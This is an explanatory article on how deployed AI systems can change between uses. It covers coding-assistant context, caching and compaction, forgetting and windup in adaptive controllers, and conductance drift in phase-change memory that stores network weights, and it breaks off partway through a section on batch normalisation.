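# Idle time and long service in deployed AI systems: the evidence on memory loss and weight drift

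## What can change in an AI system between one use and the next

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model and everything that lets people use it: the machines that hold the model, the software that feeds it text or sensor readings, and the records it can consult. Some systems run continuously. Others sit unused overnight, over a holiday or for years, and some stay in service so long that most of their surroundings change. Whether a system gets worse with idle time or long service depends on which part of it we consider.

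In the most common case, a model does not change while it sits idle. A neural network computes its output from an input and its weights, which are numbers set during training. This can be written as $y = f(x, w)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ is the weights. Running the trained network on a new input is called inference, and it reads the weights without changing them. A frozen model is one whose weights nobody updates after deployment. Time does not appear in the formula, so if an operator saves the weights of a frozen digital model, switches the machine off and reloads the intact file a year later, the model computes the same function as before.

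An unchanged model can give different replies to the same prompt. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software around it usually picks one by a random draw, so two replies a minute apart can differ. Hosted models can vary even without the draw. Willison (2025), a software developer summarising work from Thinking Machines Lab, attributes this mainly to changes in server load, which alter how many requests the server processes together in one batch. The batch size can change the order in which a chip adds up long lists of numbers. Because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which of two almost equally probable words is chosen. None of this depends on how long the model sat unused, though someone comparing a single reply from January with a single reply from June could easily mistake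 the difference for ageing.

### A coding assistant left alone over a weekend

Suppose a developer using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, quits the program mid-task at 6 p.m. on Friday. She resumes the same conversation at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as the layer around the model that provides tools and manages what text the model receives. This kind of layer is called a harness, and the text it supplies for the next reply is called the context. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, taking many steps on one task.

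The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, the harness sends the whole context again with every message: the system prompt (standing instructions from the maker of the harness), the project's own instructions, and every earlier message and tool result. So the gap of 63 hours makes no more difference to the model than the ten seconds between two messages on Friday afternoon. The result on Monday depends on whether the harness can put together the same text and whether that text is still true.

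The prompt cache, a temporary store of already processed context that makes the next request cheaper, expires first. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives it a default lifetime of five minutes, which each use renews. The five minutes run from the start of a request, so if a reply takes four minutes to arrive, the developer has about one minute left to send a follow-up that uses the cache. Subscribers who stay within their plan's included usage get an hour for the main conversation. Either way, the cache has expired by seven on Friday evening. No information is lost, because the harness sends the full text again on Monday. That request takes longer and costs more, because the provider processes all the text again instead of reading it from the cache at about a tenth of the standard input price.

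The text survives because Claude Code writes each message and tool result to a file on the developer's own disk. According to Anthropic, the messages and results come back when she resumes, and normally so does the choice of model. A command that was still running when the program ended does not restart, and a background job that ended with the program is marked in the conversation as unfinished. Some options she typed at launch on Friday, such as extra directories for the assistant to work in, apply only if she types them again.

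An instruction that is missing when a user resumes a conversation on Monday may have been lost on Friday, before the weekend began. A model accepts only so much context, and as a conversation nears the limit the harness performs compaction, in which it replaces older parts with a shorter summary or deletes them. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and key code snippets but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. The harness then rereads up to five of the files the model has worked with, choosing the most recently modified. According to Anthropic, a file of more than 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) returns only as a reference to its location. On Monday the harness loads the summary without the messages it replaced.

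If the developer had opened a new conversation instead, it would not have included the old messages. The memory store would still have carried over. It consists of records outside the model, such as notes, files or a search index, which the harness reads back in later sessions. Claude Code has a file of instructions that people write, named CLAUDE.md, and a set of notes that the model writes as it works. At the start of a session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, whichever comes first, so a note on line 230 stays on the disk but is not loaded at that point.

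Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, describe four stages at which an agent's memory of a fact can fail: writing, storage, retrieval and use. The harness may never have written the fact down. Somebody may have wiped or migrated the store. A search may have returned a similar entry, such as another client's budget. Or the model may have received the right text and still answered with the wrong value. The user sees the same wrong answer in each case, but the repair depends on which stage failed.

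The harness can change as well. Claude Code downloads new versions in the background and applies them at the next launch. Anthropic's *Changelog* dates version 2.1.113 to Friday, April 17, 2026, and version 2.1.114 to the next day, so a developer who stopped work that Friday could have resumed on Monday with a different program. By default, however, a resumed conversation keeps its original system prompt until the next compaction, according to Anthropic. The new version then runs with the old instructions until the context fills up, and the instructions may then change in the middle of a task.

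The world can also change between uses, leaving information in the model's context stale, or out of date. Suppose the model read a project file on Friday and a colleague rewrote it on Sunday. The context still contains Friday's version, because editing the file does not change the text already in the conversation. Claude Code appends a notice when a file that the model has read changes on disk, and the model can then read it again. But if the client moved the deadline in a phone call on Saturday, the context still contains only the old date until someone types in the new one.

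All this assumes that the developer quit the program. If she left it open, it may have kept working over the weekend. Anthropic lists what can happen while nobody is at the keyboard: background jobs summarise earlier conversations, a scheduled task runs at its interval and sends the full context each time, and a message from another of the user's sessions arrives as a new turn. Idle time means time in which a deployed system receives no requests or no informative input, so an assistant that checked a software build every hour until Monday was not idle, even though it was unattended.

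### Physical memory and learning rules

Two other places where change can enter lie further down, and users of a hosted assistant seldom have reason to think about them.

The physical memory that holds the weights can change. Digital memory stores each weight as a pattern of ones and zeros. A memory cell can lose a little charge and still read as a one, so a physical change alters the weight only if it is large enough to flip a bit. An operator can check for flipped bits by computing a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, before and after storage and comparing the two. Analog memory stores a weight as a physical quantity such as electrical conductance, so any drift in that quantity changes the weight.

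The other is a learning rule that somebody left running. An adaptive system keeps updating its weights or parameters while in service:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \Delta(w_k, x_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the input at step $k$, where $k$ counts updates, and $\Delta$ is the correction that the learning rule computes from that input. An adaptive system makes no updates while its power is off, just like a frozen one. But a self-tuning heating controller left on in an empty building keeps computing corrections from readings taken while nothing is happening, so it can change while idle. A model that its operator retrains every month is frozen between retrainings, and each retraining produces a new set of weights.

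When an AI system is called "frozen", only its weights are fixed. Zhu and colleagues start from this distinction, noting that an agent's state keeps changing as the harness compresses its history and the memory store grows. The coding assistant's weights are frozen, but almost everything around them can still change.

### Three measures of age

A system can be "old" in three ways. Elapsed time is clock time, whether or not anyone uses the system. Amount of use is the number of sessions, steps or training updates. Change in the world is how much the things that the system's weights or records describe have since changed. In the weekend example, each of these can increase while the others stay the same or almost the same.

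If nobody touches a project between Friday and Monday, the prompt cache expires and nothing else changes. After six weeks of leave, however, a developer may find the conversation gone, even though nobody has used the assistant or changed the code. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps local transcripts for 30 days by default and deletes older session files when it starts up.

For use alone, go back to Friday afternoon and let her ask several hundred questions about code that no one is editing. Within a few hours the context fills, compaction runs, and an early instruction drops out. A script could send the same questions in less time, or spread them over a year. Zhu and colleagues write the growth of an agent's memory as

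$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t; \theta)$$

where $M_t$ is the memory at session $t$, $H_t$ is that session's dialogue, $U$ is the rule for writing to memory, and $\theta$ covers the settings of the memory system, including the model inside it. The $t$ in this formula is a number of sessions. If no session takes place, the memory does not take a step, however long the gap.

An assistant's context can become wrong because only the world has changed. If the assistant stops work at six on Friday and a colleague rewrites the file a minute later, its context is already wrong, even though it has done no further work.

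Designers can make either use or idle time trigger the same loss. Coder's coding tool, Mux, offers two kinds of automatic compaction, which replaces a conversation with a summary. Usage-based compaction runs when a conversation reaches a set share of the model's context limit, 70% by default. Idle-based compaction is optional and runs after a workspace has been inactive for a period. Even when the loss follows idle time, a software timer causes it, and a different setting would prevent it.

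After six months of ordinary service, an assistant is older, has handled more sessions, and is used in a world that has changed, so comparing its first month with its sixth can't show which of these caused any harm. To isolate one factor, an experimenter has to hold the others constant. They can test age by storing a system untouched and giving it the identical input later, use by running hundreds of sessions in a day over facts that never change, and changes in the world by asking an unchanged model newer questions.

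Software updates fit none of the three. Zhu and colleagues divide decline into a part that accumulates as an agent's state grows and a part triggered by events, including a fact changing and an operator replacing the model. These two events are worth separating because a changed fact requires a new record, while a bad update requires a software repair.

### "Forgetting" and "drift"

Machine learning, electronics and control engineering all study these changes, and they attach the same two words to different things.

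In machine learning, forgetting usually means catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill when engineers train a network on something else. A network that receives no new training keeps the skill. Drift in machine learning usually refers to changes in the data, such as changes in customers, prices or language, while the model stays the same. In electronics, drift means a slow change in a physical quantity, such as a component's resistance, and retention means how long a memory cell holds its state. In control engineering, drift means that parameter estimates wander under continued updating, and designers add forgetting on purpose. A "forgetting factor" $\lambda$ slightly below 1 gives a measurement $k$ steps old the weight $\lambda^k$, so with $\lambda = 0.99$ a measurement from a hundred steps ago counts about 37% as much as a new one.

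"The model drifted over the winter" can mean that the customers changed, that the chip changed, or that a learning rule kept running. Users of chat assistants speak even more loosely when they say the assistant forgot. They mean that a reply ignored something from earlier, which may be due to compaction, a failed search of the memory store, or a fault in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces one such fault to sessions idle for over an hour.

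From here on, weight drift means an unintended change in stored or learned weights, whether from physical causes or continued updating. Catastrophic forgetting has its usual machine-learning meaning. Stale information is information that is out of date, and a fact is lost from the context or the memory store when it is no longer there.

### What each kind of study can show

Hardly any study covers more than one or two of these changes, and results for one often don't apply to another. A computer can simulate two hundred sessions in a day, but this doesn't show what state a chip would be in after two hundred days on a shelf. Similarly, if a network loses a skill under new training, that isn't evidence that it would lose the skill without further training.

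| Kind of evidence | What advances | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of adaptive systems | Updates on inputs that carry no new information | The conditions under which parameters settle or wander |
| Laboratory measurements of analog memory | Elapsed time | How fast stored weights change in a given device, and at what cost in accuracy |
| Studies of stored and standby equipment | Elapsed time, sometimes with tests or start-ups | How often hardware develops faults while it waits |
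| Training experiments | Training updates | Which skills a network loses as it learns others |
| Tests across time | Change in the world | How a fixed model or an old context copes with newer facts |
| Simulated deployments of agents | Sessions | Where memory fails as records pile up |
| Experiments on safety rules | Length of context and compaction | Whether an agent still obeys a rule that its context no longer contains |
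| Field records and incident reports | All of them at once | What happened in real service, though often not which change caused it |

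## Theory: what adaptive systems do when their inputs carry no new information

Control engineers worked out decades ago what happens when a learning rule keeps running on inputs that contain nothing new. Their exact results hold for simple systems, such as a self-tuning heating controller left on in an empty building. The calculations for that controller are short enough to follow by hand.

Suppose the controller has to learn only $\theta$, the rate in °C per hour at which the heater warms the building at full power. Once a second, the controller reads the heater's power $\phi$, as a fraction of full power, and the rate of warming $y$. If we ignore heat loss for now, $y = \phi\theta$ plus sensor noise. Because $\theta$ may change as the heater wears, recent readings should count for more than old ones.

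### Recursive least squares with a forgetting factor

The standard tool for this job is recursive least squares (RLS), which corrects an estimate after each reading instead of refitting all the data. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, write the cost that RLS minimises at step $k$ as

$$J_k(\hat\theta) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \lambda^{k-i}\,\lVert y_i - \phi_i\hat\theta\rVert^2 + \lambda^{k+1}(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^{\mathrm T}R\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$$

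Here $\hat\theta$ is any candidate estimate. The sum is of its squared prediction errors, and the forgetting factor $\lambda$ shrinks older errors more. The last term penalises distance from the engineer's first guess $\theta_0$. The matrix $R$ sets the strength of this penalty, which also fades over time. The formula also covers systems with many parameters, where $\theta$ is a list of numbers and the regressor $\phi_i$ holds the inputs that multiply them.

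Two updates find the minimum at each step:

$$P_{k+1}^{-1} = \lambda P_k^{-1} + \phi_k^{\mathrm T}\phi_k$$

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + P_{k+1}\phi_k^{\mathrm T}e_k$$

The covariance matrix $P$ measures how uncertain the estimate is, and its inverse measures how much information the estimator holds. The first update discounts the old information by $\lambda$ and adds what the new reading contributes. The second takes the prediction error, $e_k = y_k - \phi_k\theta_k$, and moves the estimate in proportion to $P$, so a large $P$ means large corrections. Software usually avoids inverting a matrix at every step by updating $P$ itself:

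$$P_{k+1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[P_k - P_k\phi_k^{\mathrm T}(\lambda I + \phi_kP_k\phi_k^{\mathrm T})^{-1}\phi_kP_k\right]$$

According to Goel and colleagues, engineers typically find a suitable forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error. With $\lambda = 1$, old data keep their full weight, but $P$ keeps shrinking as data arrive, and new errors eventually have almost no effect on the estimates. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (Shin and Lee, 2020) gives this as the reason RLS needs forgetting to follow parameters that change.

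Forgetting is safe as long as new information keeps replacing the old. The condition for this is persistent excitation: inputs must keep varying enough to determine every parameter. Formally, there must be a window length $N$ and positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ such that, for every starting step $j$,

$$\alpha I \le \sum_{i=j}^{j+N}\phi_i^{\mathrm T}\phi_i \le \beta I$$

The lower bound requires every window, however late in the system's life, to contain at least a fixed amount of information about every combination of parameters. The more parameters there are, the more the input must vary. A constant non-zero input is enough for one parameter, a single sine wave can determine two, and white noise can determine any number. Under persistent excitation, with $\lambda < 1$ and no sensor noise, the estimate converges geometrically to the true values and $P$ stays within bounds.

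### With the heating off

Now the building empties and the heating goes off. The power $\phi_k$ is zero at every step, so the updates reduce to

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k, \qquad P_{k+1} = P_k/\lambda$$

The estimate stays constant while $P$ grows geometrically, so monitoring only the estimate would not reveal the growth. With $\lambda = 0.999$ and one update a second, $P$ grows by a factor of $0.999^{-3600}$, or about 37, in an hour.

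The trouble comes with the first reading after the pause. At full power, the estimate moves by a share $P/(\lambda + P)$ of the prediction error. In long steady running at full power $P$ settles at $1-\lambda$, or 0.001, and each reading moves the estimate by a thousandth of its error. A pause changes that share quickly:

| Time with the heating off | Growth of $P$ | Share of the first error that enters the estimate |
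|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 hour | 37 | 3.5% |
| 2 hours | 1,300 | 57% |
| 4 hours | 1.8 million | 99.9% |

If the true rate is 4°C per hour and a noisy first reading comes in at 5, the estimate moves to 4.001 without a pause, to 4.04 after a one-hour pause, and almost to 5 after a four-hour pause. After the four-hour pause, the estimator behaves like a newly installed one. It gives the second reading a weight of about a half and the third about a third, so the noise averages out over the following minutes, provided nothing has acted on the bad estimate in the meantime.

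Restarting the heater at low power is worse, because a small error at low power implies a very large one at full power. At 1% of full power, the same one-degree error after four hours moves the estimate by about 15°C per hour.

Engineers call this growth windup or covariance windup. Shin and Lee say it occurs because the algorithm discounts old information about every parameter, but incoming data replace it only where the input excites the system. The problem persists in current robot-learning methods. *Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) derives the same result, with the information shrinking as $\lambda^k$ when excitation stops. A table in *Adaptive Koopman Predictive Control without Persistent Excitation via Matrix Normal Invariant Priors* (2026) lists the covariance of RLS with plain forgetting as unbounded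 in that case.

Windup depends on the number of updates, not on elapsed time. If the controller updated once a minute, an idle hour would raise $P$ by only 6%. With the power off, $P$ would not change at all. The choice of $\lambda$ matters just as much. With an update every second, an idle hour at $\lambda = 0.9999$ raises $P$ by 43%, while an hour at $\lambda = 0.99$ multiplies it by about $5\times10^{15}$.

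Some growth in $P$ is reasonable because the heater may have changed during the pause, making the old estimate less reliable, but the growth should not be geometric. A Kalman filter that models the parameter as taking small random steps adds a fixed amount to $P$ at each update instead of dividing $P$ by $\lambda$. If it were tuned to give each reading the same 0.1% share in steady running, it would give the first reading after four idle hours a share of about 1.5%.

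### Steady input that leaves the parameters undetermined

Many idle buildings keep their heating on low. Let the controller now learn two parameters, the heater's strength $\theta_1$ and the rate of heat loss $\theta_2$:

$$y = \theta_1\,p - \theta_2\,\Delta T$$

Here $p$ is the power and $\Delta T$ is the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. Suppose a thermostat holds the building steady at half power and ten degrees above the outdoor air. A heater strength of 4 with a loss rate of 0.2 predicts no change in temperature, and so does a strength of 2 with a loss rate of 0.1. A strong heater in a leaky building therefore gives the same readings as a weak one in a well-insulated building, and more readings won't distinguish them while the building stays in this steady state.

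Goel and colleagues prove that in noise-free RLS the prediction error goes to zero whether or not the input is persistently exciting, so a small prediction error does not show that the parameter estimates are right. In one example, a constant input drives a simple two-parameter system, and the predictions become perfect even though the estimates settle on the wrong values. In another, an input made of three sine waves switches to a constant at step 2,500. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the information about one combination of parameters then decays to zero, while the constant input keeps renewing the information about the other.

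Once that information has gone, noise can move the estimate a long way, because the input to a real system is never perfectly constant and windup magnifies the response to its small fluctuations. Suppose the steady part of the input has size 1, independent fluctuations in the undetermined direction have a typical size of 0.001, and the output noise has a typical size of 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.999$, the usual formula for the long-run error of weighted least squares gives a random error of about 0.002 in the combination of parameters that the steady input determines, and about 2.2, a thousand times larger, in the combination that only the fluctuations reveal. The estimates drift along a line on which nearly every point fits the readings equally well.

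Rounding errors can have the same effect even when the data contain no noise. Goel and colleagues fitted ten parameters to a system driven by those three sine waves, which excite only six directions. With $\lambda = 0.999$, $P$ grew so lopsided that rounding errors corrupted the calculation and the estimate diverged.

### Bursting in adaptive control

A drifting estimate does little harm until it is used for something new. In the heating example, the true parameters are 4 and 0.2, and at full power the building warms at 2°C per hour. If the estimates have drifted to 2 and 0.1 over the holiday, the controller predicts 1°C per hour and starts the heating about twice as far in advance as it should. In a feedback loop the harm can be much greater, because the controller's output affects the next reading.

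In *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, Anderson (1985) examined several well-known algorithms for identifying linear control systems and found that in some cases the system's variables burst and then subside. He traced this to input that lacked persistent excitation and proposed adding signals with a rich mix of frequencies. A reviewer of the paper objected that the adaptation algorithms in a 1981 book by Fomin, Fradkov and Yakubovich avoid bursting.

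Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, showed that this problem affects any algorithm for a linear model that converges to the right parameters under good excitation, keeps its estimates within a known range and adapts at finite speed. For any wrong parameter value, the input can be so weak that the true and wrong values give almost the same output, and a small disturbance can make up the difference. The data then match the wrong value exactly, so an algorithm that learns properly from data will converge to it. When the input becomes strong again, a large error appears, and its size depends on the input and on the range of parameters the designer allowed. A smaller disturbance makes the drift take longer but doesn't reduce the error.

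Tsakalis then simulated a simple controller whose correct feedback gain was −1, a value that damps the output. For 85 time units, the reference signal was small and a disturbance added damping equivalent to a gain of −5. The adaptation rule moved the controller's gain to about +4, so the two together still came to −1 and the output looked right. Then the disturbance stopped and the reference signal rose. A gain of +4 on its own amplifies the output, so the error rose sharply until the rule had corrected the gain. The cycle repeated every 100 time units, and the bursts of error did not die out.

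The same burst can occur when the estimate has not moved. In another of Tsakalis's proofs, the input is zero, the estimate stays fixed, and the true parameters slowly change. He calls the estimator "blind" to this drift because, with zero input, parameter error can't affect the output. An engineer who sees a burst can't tell from its size alone whether the estimate moved or the plant changed.

Tsakalis constructed these worst cases on purpose, so they don't show how often such behavior occurs in real controllers. But they help explain why practitioners were wary. Anderson (2005) defends that distrust in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* and lists bursting among the unexpected instabilities behind it.

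### Protecting an estimator during a quiet period

The simplest protection is to stop adapting while the inputs carry no new information. *Passive Identification of Unequal Phase Grid Impedances by Phase-Domain Source Cancellation* (2026), which estimates the electrical impedance of a power grid from whatever disturbances happen to occur, accepts an RLS update only when a measure of excitation exceeds a threshold. Between disturbances, both the estimate and the accumulated information stay fixed. Old samples therefore lose weight only when new ones are accepted, however long that takes. If the plant has changed in the meantime, the estimator needs many samples to catch up, because $P$ is still small when excitation returns.

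Switching forgetting on or off for all parameters at once is too crude when the input excites only some of them. Directional forgetting treats them separately. Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, give the example of a regressor $[1\ 1\ 0]$, which contains information about the sum of the first two parameters but none about the third. Their algorithm discounts old information only in the directions that the current regressor excites, and they prove upper and lower bounds on $P$ without assuming persistent excitation. The variable-direction forgetting of Goel and colleagues works similarly. On the ten-parameter problem where ordinary RLS diverged, it kept both $P$ and the estimate bounded, but the estimate still did not reach the true values, because no forgetting rule can recover information that the input never contained.

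Shin and Lee point out that directional methods generally converge more slowly than ordinary forgetting, and that some variants stop tracking altogether in certain directions. Their alternative keeps uniform forgetting and adds a small constant $\delta$ to the information at each step. With no input, the information falls to a floor of $\delta/(1-\lambda)$ instead of zero. For the one-parameter heater, $\delta = 0.1$ would cap $P$ at 0.01, so the first full-power reading after even a very long pause would make up about 1% of the updated estimate.

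Dead zones work on the error instead of the input. The rule ignores any prediction error below a threshold, since a small error may be only noise. In Tsakalis's simulation, the disturbance could not exceed 0.5 and the threshold was 0.6. The bursts became much smaller, but average performance got worse, and the error peaked near 2 when the reference signal was large. Tsakalis also proves that dead zones give no such protection when the true parameters change over time. A more elaborate method, which keeps narrowing the range of parameter values consistent with the measurements, did better in the same simulation, but it needs more computation and its guarantees also cover only systems that don't change.

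Anderson's remedy is to supply the missing information by adding a varied signal. In the empty building, this would mean heating and cooling the rooms only to learn about them. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) ties the size of the added signal to $P$, so the signal fades as the estimate converges. The paper leaves forgetting factors to future work. With $\lambda < 1$ and a bounded input, $P$ never shrinks to zero, so the added signal would presumably have to continue for as long as the system runs.

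### Leakage and its half-life

Leakage, or sigma-modification, prevents runaway parameters by pulling them steadily towards zero. For a simple gradient rule it can be written as

$$\theta_{k+1} = (1-\gamma\sigma)\,\theta_k + \gamma\,\phi_k^{\mathrm T}(y_k - \phi_k\theta_k)$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the pull. While the system is in use, the prediction error counteracts the pull. With $\gamma = 0.001$, $\sigma = 0.01$ and the heater at full power, the estimate settles at 3.96 instead of the true 4.

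When the heating goes off, only the pull remains. The estimate shrinks by a factor $1-\gamma\sigma$ at each update, which gives it a half-life of

$$k_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\gamma\sigma)} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\gamma\sigma}$$

With these settings that is about 69,300 updates, or 19 hours at one a second. After a 63-hour weekend only about 10% of the estimate is left, so the controller starts Monday with an estimated heating rate of roughly 0.4°C per hour. RLS with forgetting would have kept the estimate but made it less certain. Designers can soften the effect of leakage by pulling the estimate towards a sensible default instead of zero, so that an idle controller drifts back to its factory settings. Weight decay in neural network training uses the same kind of pull.

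Leakage keeps the parameters bounded but does not always prevent bursts. In *The dynamics of bursting in simple adaptive feedback systems with leakage*, Rey, Bitmead and Johnson (1991) found bursting in three small examples that lacked persistent excitation, one of them an adaptive echo canceller.

### Networks whose state fades by design

In some neural networks, forgetting over time is a feature that training tunes. A recurrent network reads its inputs in order and carries a hidden state, a list of numbers summarising what it has read so far. GRU-D is a recurrent network for records with irregular gaps, such as hospital measurements. Before each new input it shrinks the hidden state $h$ according to the time since earlier observations:

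$$\gamma_t = \exp\{-\max(0,\; W_\gamma\delta_t + b_\gamma)\}, \qquad \hat h_{t-1} = \gamma_t \odot h_{t-1}$$

The vector $\delta_t$ holds the time since each input variable was last observed, $W_\gamma$ and $b_\gamma$ are learned in training, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. If one element has a decay rate of 0.1 per hour and no offset, its half-life is about 7 hours, and 9% of it remains after a day. GRU-D treats missing inputs similarly, letting the last measured value fade towards the average for that variable. A blood pressure reading from an hour ago is much more informative about a patient's current state than one from last week.

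The weights of a deployed GRU-D are frozen, and only its state decays. This decay follows elapsed time more strictly than windup or leakage does, because the network calculates it from timestamps when the next input arrives. Switching the computer off for the weekend therefore doesn't affect the decay, but a wrong clock would make the network discount its state for a gap that never happened.

In other recurrent designs, the state decays with each token instead. A retention network (RetNet) multiplies each part of its state by a fixed factor whenever a token arrives. With a factor of 31/32, the contribution of an old token halves every 22 tokens. State-space models such as Mamba compute the factor from the token, using a formula that includes a quantity called the step size, which does not measure time. If a user pauses for a month between two tokens and the software saves the state, the model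 continues exactly as it would have after a one-second pause.

### What carries over to large neural networks

The mechanisms that depend on updating do not apply to a frozen language model, which has no $P$ to grow and no leak to change its weights. They become relevant only if an operator lets the network keep learning in service, and even then the operator is unlikely to use full RLS. $P$ has an entry for every pair of parameters, and *OLR-WAA* (2025) cites the resulting quadratic complexity as a reason RLS is less practical in high dimensions. For a network with 7 billion weights, $P$ would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries.

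Plain gradient descent keeps no such matrix. If an input produces no gradient, the weights do not change and the next step is no larger than usual. Adam, a widely used optimiser for neural networks, has a mild effect similar to windup. It divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. If training continues on data that give a weight no gradient, that average is multiplied by 0.999 at each step at the usual setting, and the next gradient causes an unusually large step. But Adam also averages the gradients, which limits this first step to about 3.2 times the learning rate, however long the weight went without a gradient.

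The convergence theorems don't apply to large networks, because they assume that the output is linear in the parameters and that one true set of parameters exists. In a large network, many different sets of weights compute nearly the same function, so distance from the "true" weights has little meaning.

Narrow inputs can leave a large network's weights underdetermined, as they do in simpler adaptive systems. *Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning* describes a small version of this problem in robots whose models use localised features, each of which responds only near one region of the robot's possible states. While the robot works outside a feature's region, the data hardly constrain the weights on that feature. Similarly, a large network that keeps training on a narrow stream of inputs can keep its errors on that stream near zero while its behaviour on everything else changes.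 Experiments are needed to measure how much it changes, because in a nonlinear network every update also alters which directions in weight space the next input will excite.

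## Laboratory measurements: weights stored in analog memory

Researchers have studied phase-change memory more than any other kind of analog memory for storing a network's weights. The weights start to drift within seconds of being written and continue to drift ever more slowly, whether or not anyone uses the chip.

### Multiplying with a grid of conductances

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results. A conventional processor stores the weights in one place and does the arithmetic in another, so it uses much of its energy moving weights between the two. Analog in-memory computing avoids this by doing the multiplication inside the memory.

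Each weight is stored as the conductance of a tiny device in a grid, which measures how easily the device lets current through. The chip applies each input as a voltage along a row. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is its conductance times the voltage, and the currents from all the devices in a column add up in a shared wire. If two devices in a column have conductances of 10 and 5 microsiemens (µS) and receive 0.2 and 0.1 volts, their currents are 2 and 0.5 microamps, which add up to 2.5 microamps. A converter turns this sum into a digital number.

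To write a trained weight $W$ to the chip, engineers scale it to a target conductance:

$$G = W\,\frac{G_{max}}{W_{max}}$$

Here $W_{max}$ is the largest weight in the layer and $G_{max}$ is the highest conductance the devices can reliably hold. Since a conductance can't be negative, a weight usually needs two devices, and the circuit subtracts one current from the other.

### Why phase-change memory drifts

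A phase-change device contains a small volume of an alloy, typically of germanium, antimony and tellurium, between two electrodes. The alloy conducts well when it is crystalline and poorly when it is amorphous, meaning that its atoms are disordered. A short, strong pulse of current melts a small region, which then cools too fast to crystallise. Engineers choose the pulses to control how much amorphous material lies in the current's path, which lets them set the conductance to almost any value within a range.

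Sudden cooling leaves the amorphous region in an unstable arrangement, and its atoms gradually settle into more stable ones. Katti, Ruah and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes2IMC*, attribute the drift to this process, known as structural relaxation. It lowers the conductance over time according to

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

where $t$ is the time since programming, $t_0$ is the time of the first reading and $\nu$ is the drift exponent. The exponent depends on the material and on how much of it is amorphous. The formula has no term for the number of multiplications the device has performed.

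With a first reading at 20 seconds, the law gives these remaining shares of the conductance:

| Time since programming | $\nu = 0.03$ | $\nu = 0.05$ | $\nu = 0.07$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% | 77% | 70% |
| 1 day | 78% | 66% | 56% |
| 1 year | 65% | 49% | 37% |

Each tenfold increase in the time since programming reduces a device's conductance by the same fraction, about 11% for an exponent of 0.05. The loss over an idle period therefore depends on how long ago the device was programmed. A device programmed 20 seconds before a 63-hour weekend loses 37% of its conductance by Monday, while one programmed a year earlier loses about 0.04% of its remaining conductance.

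The table also shows why drift is hard to correct. After a year, two equal weights stored in devices with drift exponents of 0.03 and 0.07 are at 65% and 37% of their original value. If the chip multiplies both by the factor that restores their average, the first ends up 28% too large and the second 28% too small.

### An image classifier on a phase-change chip

In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020) measured how conductance drift affects ResNet-32, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. They stored each of the network's 361,722 weights in two devices on a prototype IBM chip, adjusting and rereading each device up to 55 times to get it close to its target. Over the following day, they read all the conductances at intervals and used them to run the network in software.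 The drift was therefore measured on real devices, but the chip did not perform the multiplications.

Twenty-five seconds after programming, the network classified 93.75% of the test images correctly, close to the original software version's 93.87%. Without correction, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, within about 1,000 seconds.

A small physical change caused this collapse. The average exponent in these devices was about 0.06, so the typical conductance had fallen by only a fifth since the first reading. But weaker weights in one layer send a weaker signal to the next, which weakens it again. In a plain chain of ten layers, losing a fifth at each would leave 11% of the signal. The arithmetic is less simple for ResNet-32, which has shortcuts between layers and digital adjustments after them, but Joshi and colleagues also attribute the collapse to shrinking weights that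 stop signals from propagating properly.

### Global drift compensation

Because much of the loss is common to all devices, one number per grid can undo a large part of it. Global drift compensation finds that number by measuring the devices:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{L} I_m}{V_{cal}\,\sum_{m=1}^{L}\sum_{n=1}^{N} G_{mn}(t_0)}$$

Just after programming, the system adds up the conductances $G_{mn}(t_0)$ in $L$ chosen columns of $N$ devices each, multiplies the sum by a fixed test voltage $V_{cal}$ and saves the result in digital memory. Later it applies the same voltage to every row and adds up the currents $I_m$ from those columns. Dividing the new total by the saved one gives $\hat\alpha$, the share of the conductance that remains. From then on, the chip multiplies the grid's outputs by $1/\hat\alpha$. If 66% remains after a day, the factor is about 1.5.

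The method needs neither a clock nor the drift law. With it, the image classifier's accuracy stayed above 92.6% for the whole day. A common factor cannot correct the remaining loss. Random electrical noise made the accuracy fluctuate, and differences in drift between devices made it decline steadily.

### Recalibrated batch normalisation

Joshi and colleagues then tried a finer correction. ResNet-32 already adjusts the output $z$ of nearly every layer digitally, by a step called batch normalisation:

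$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

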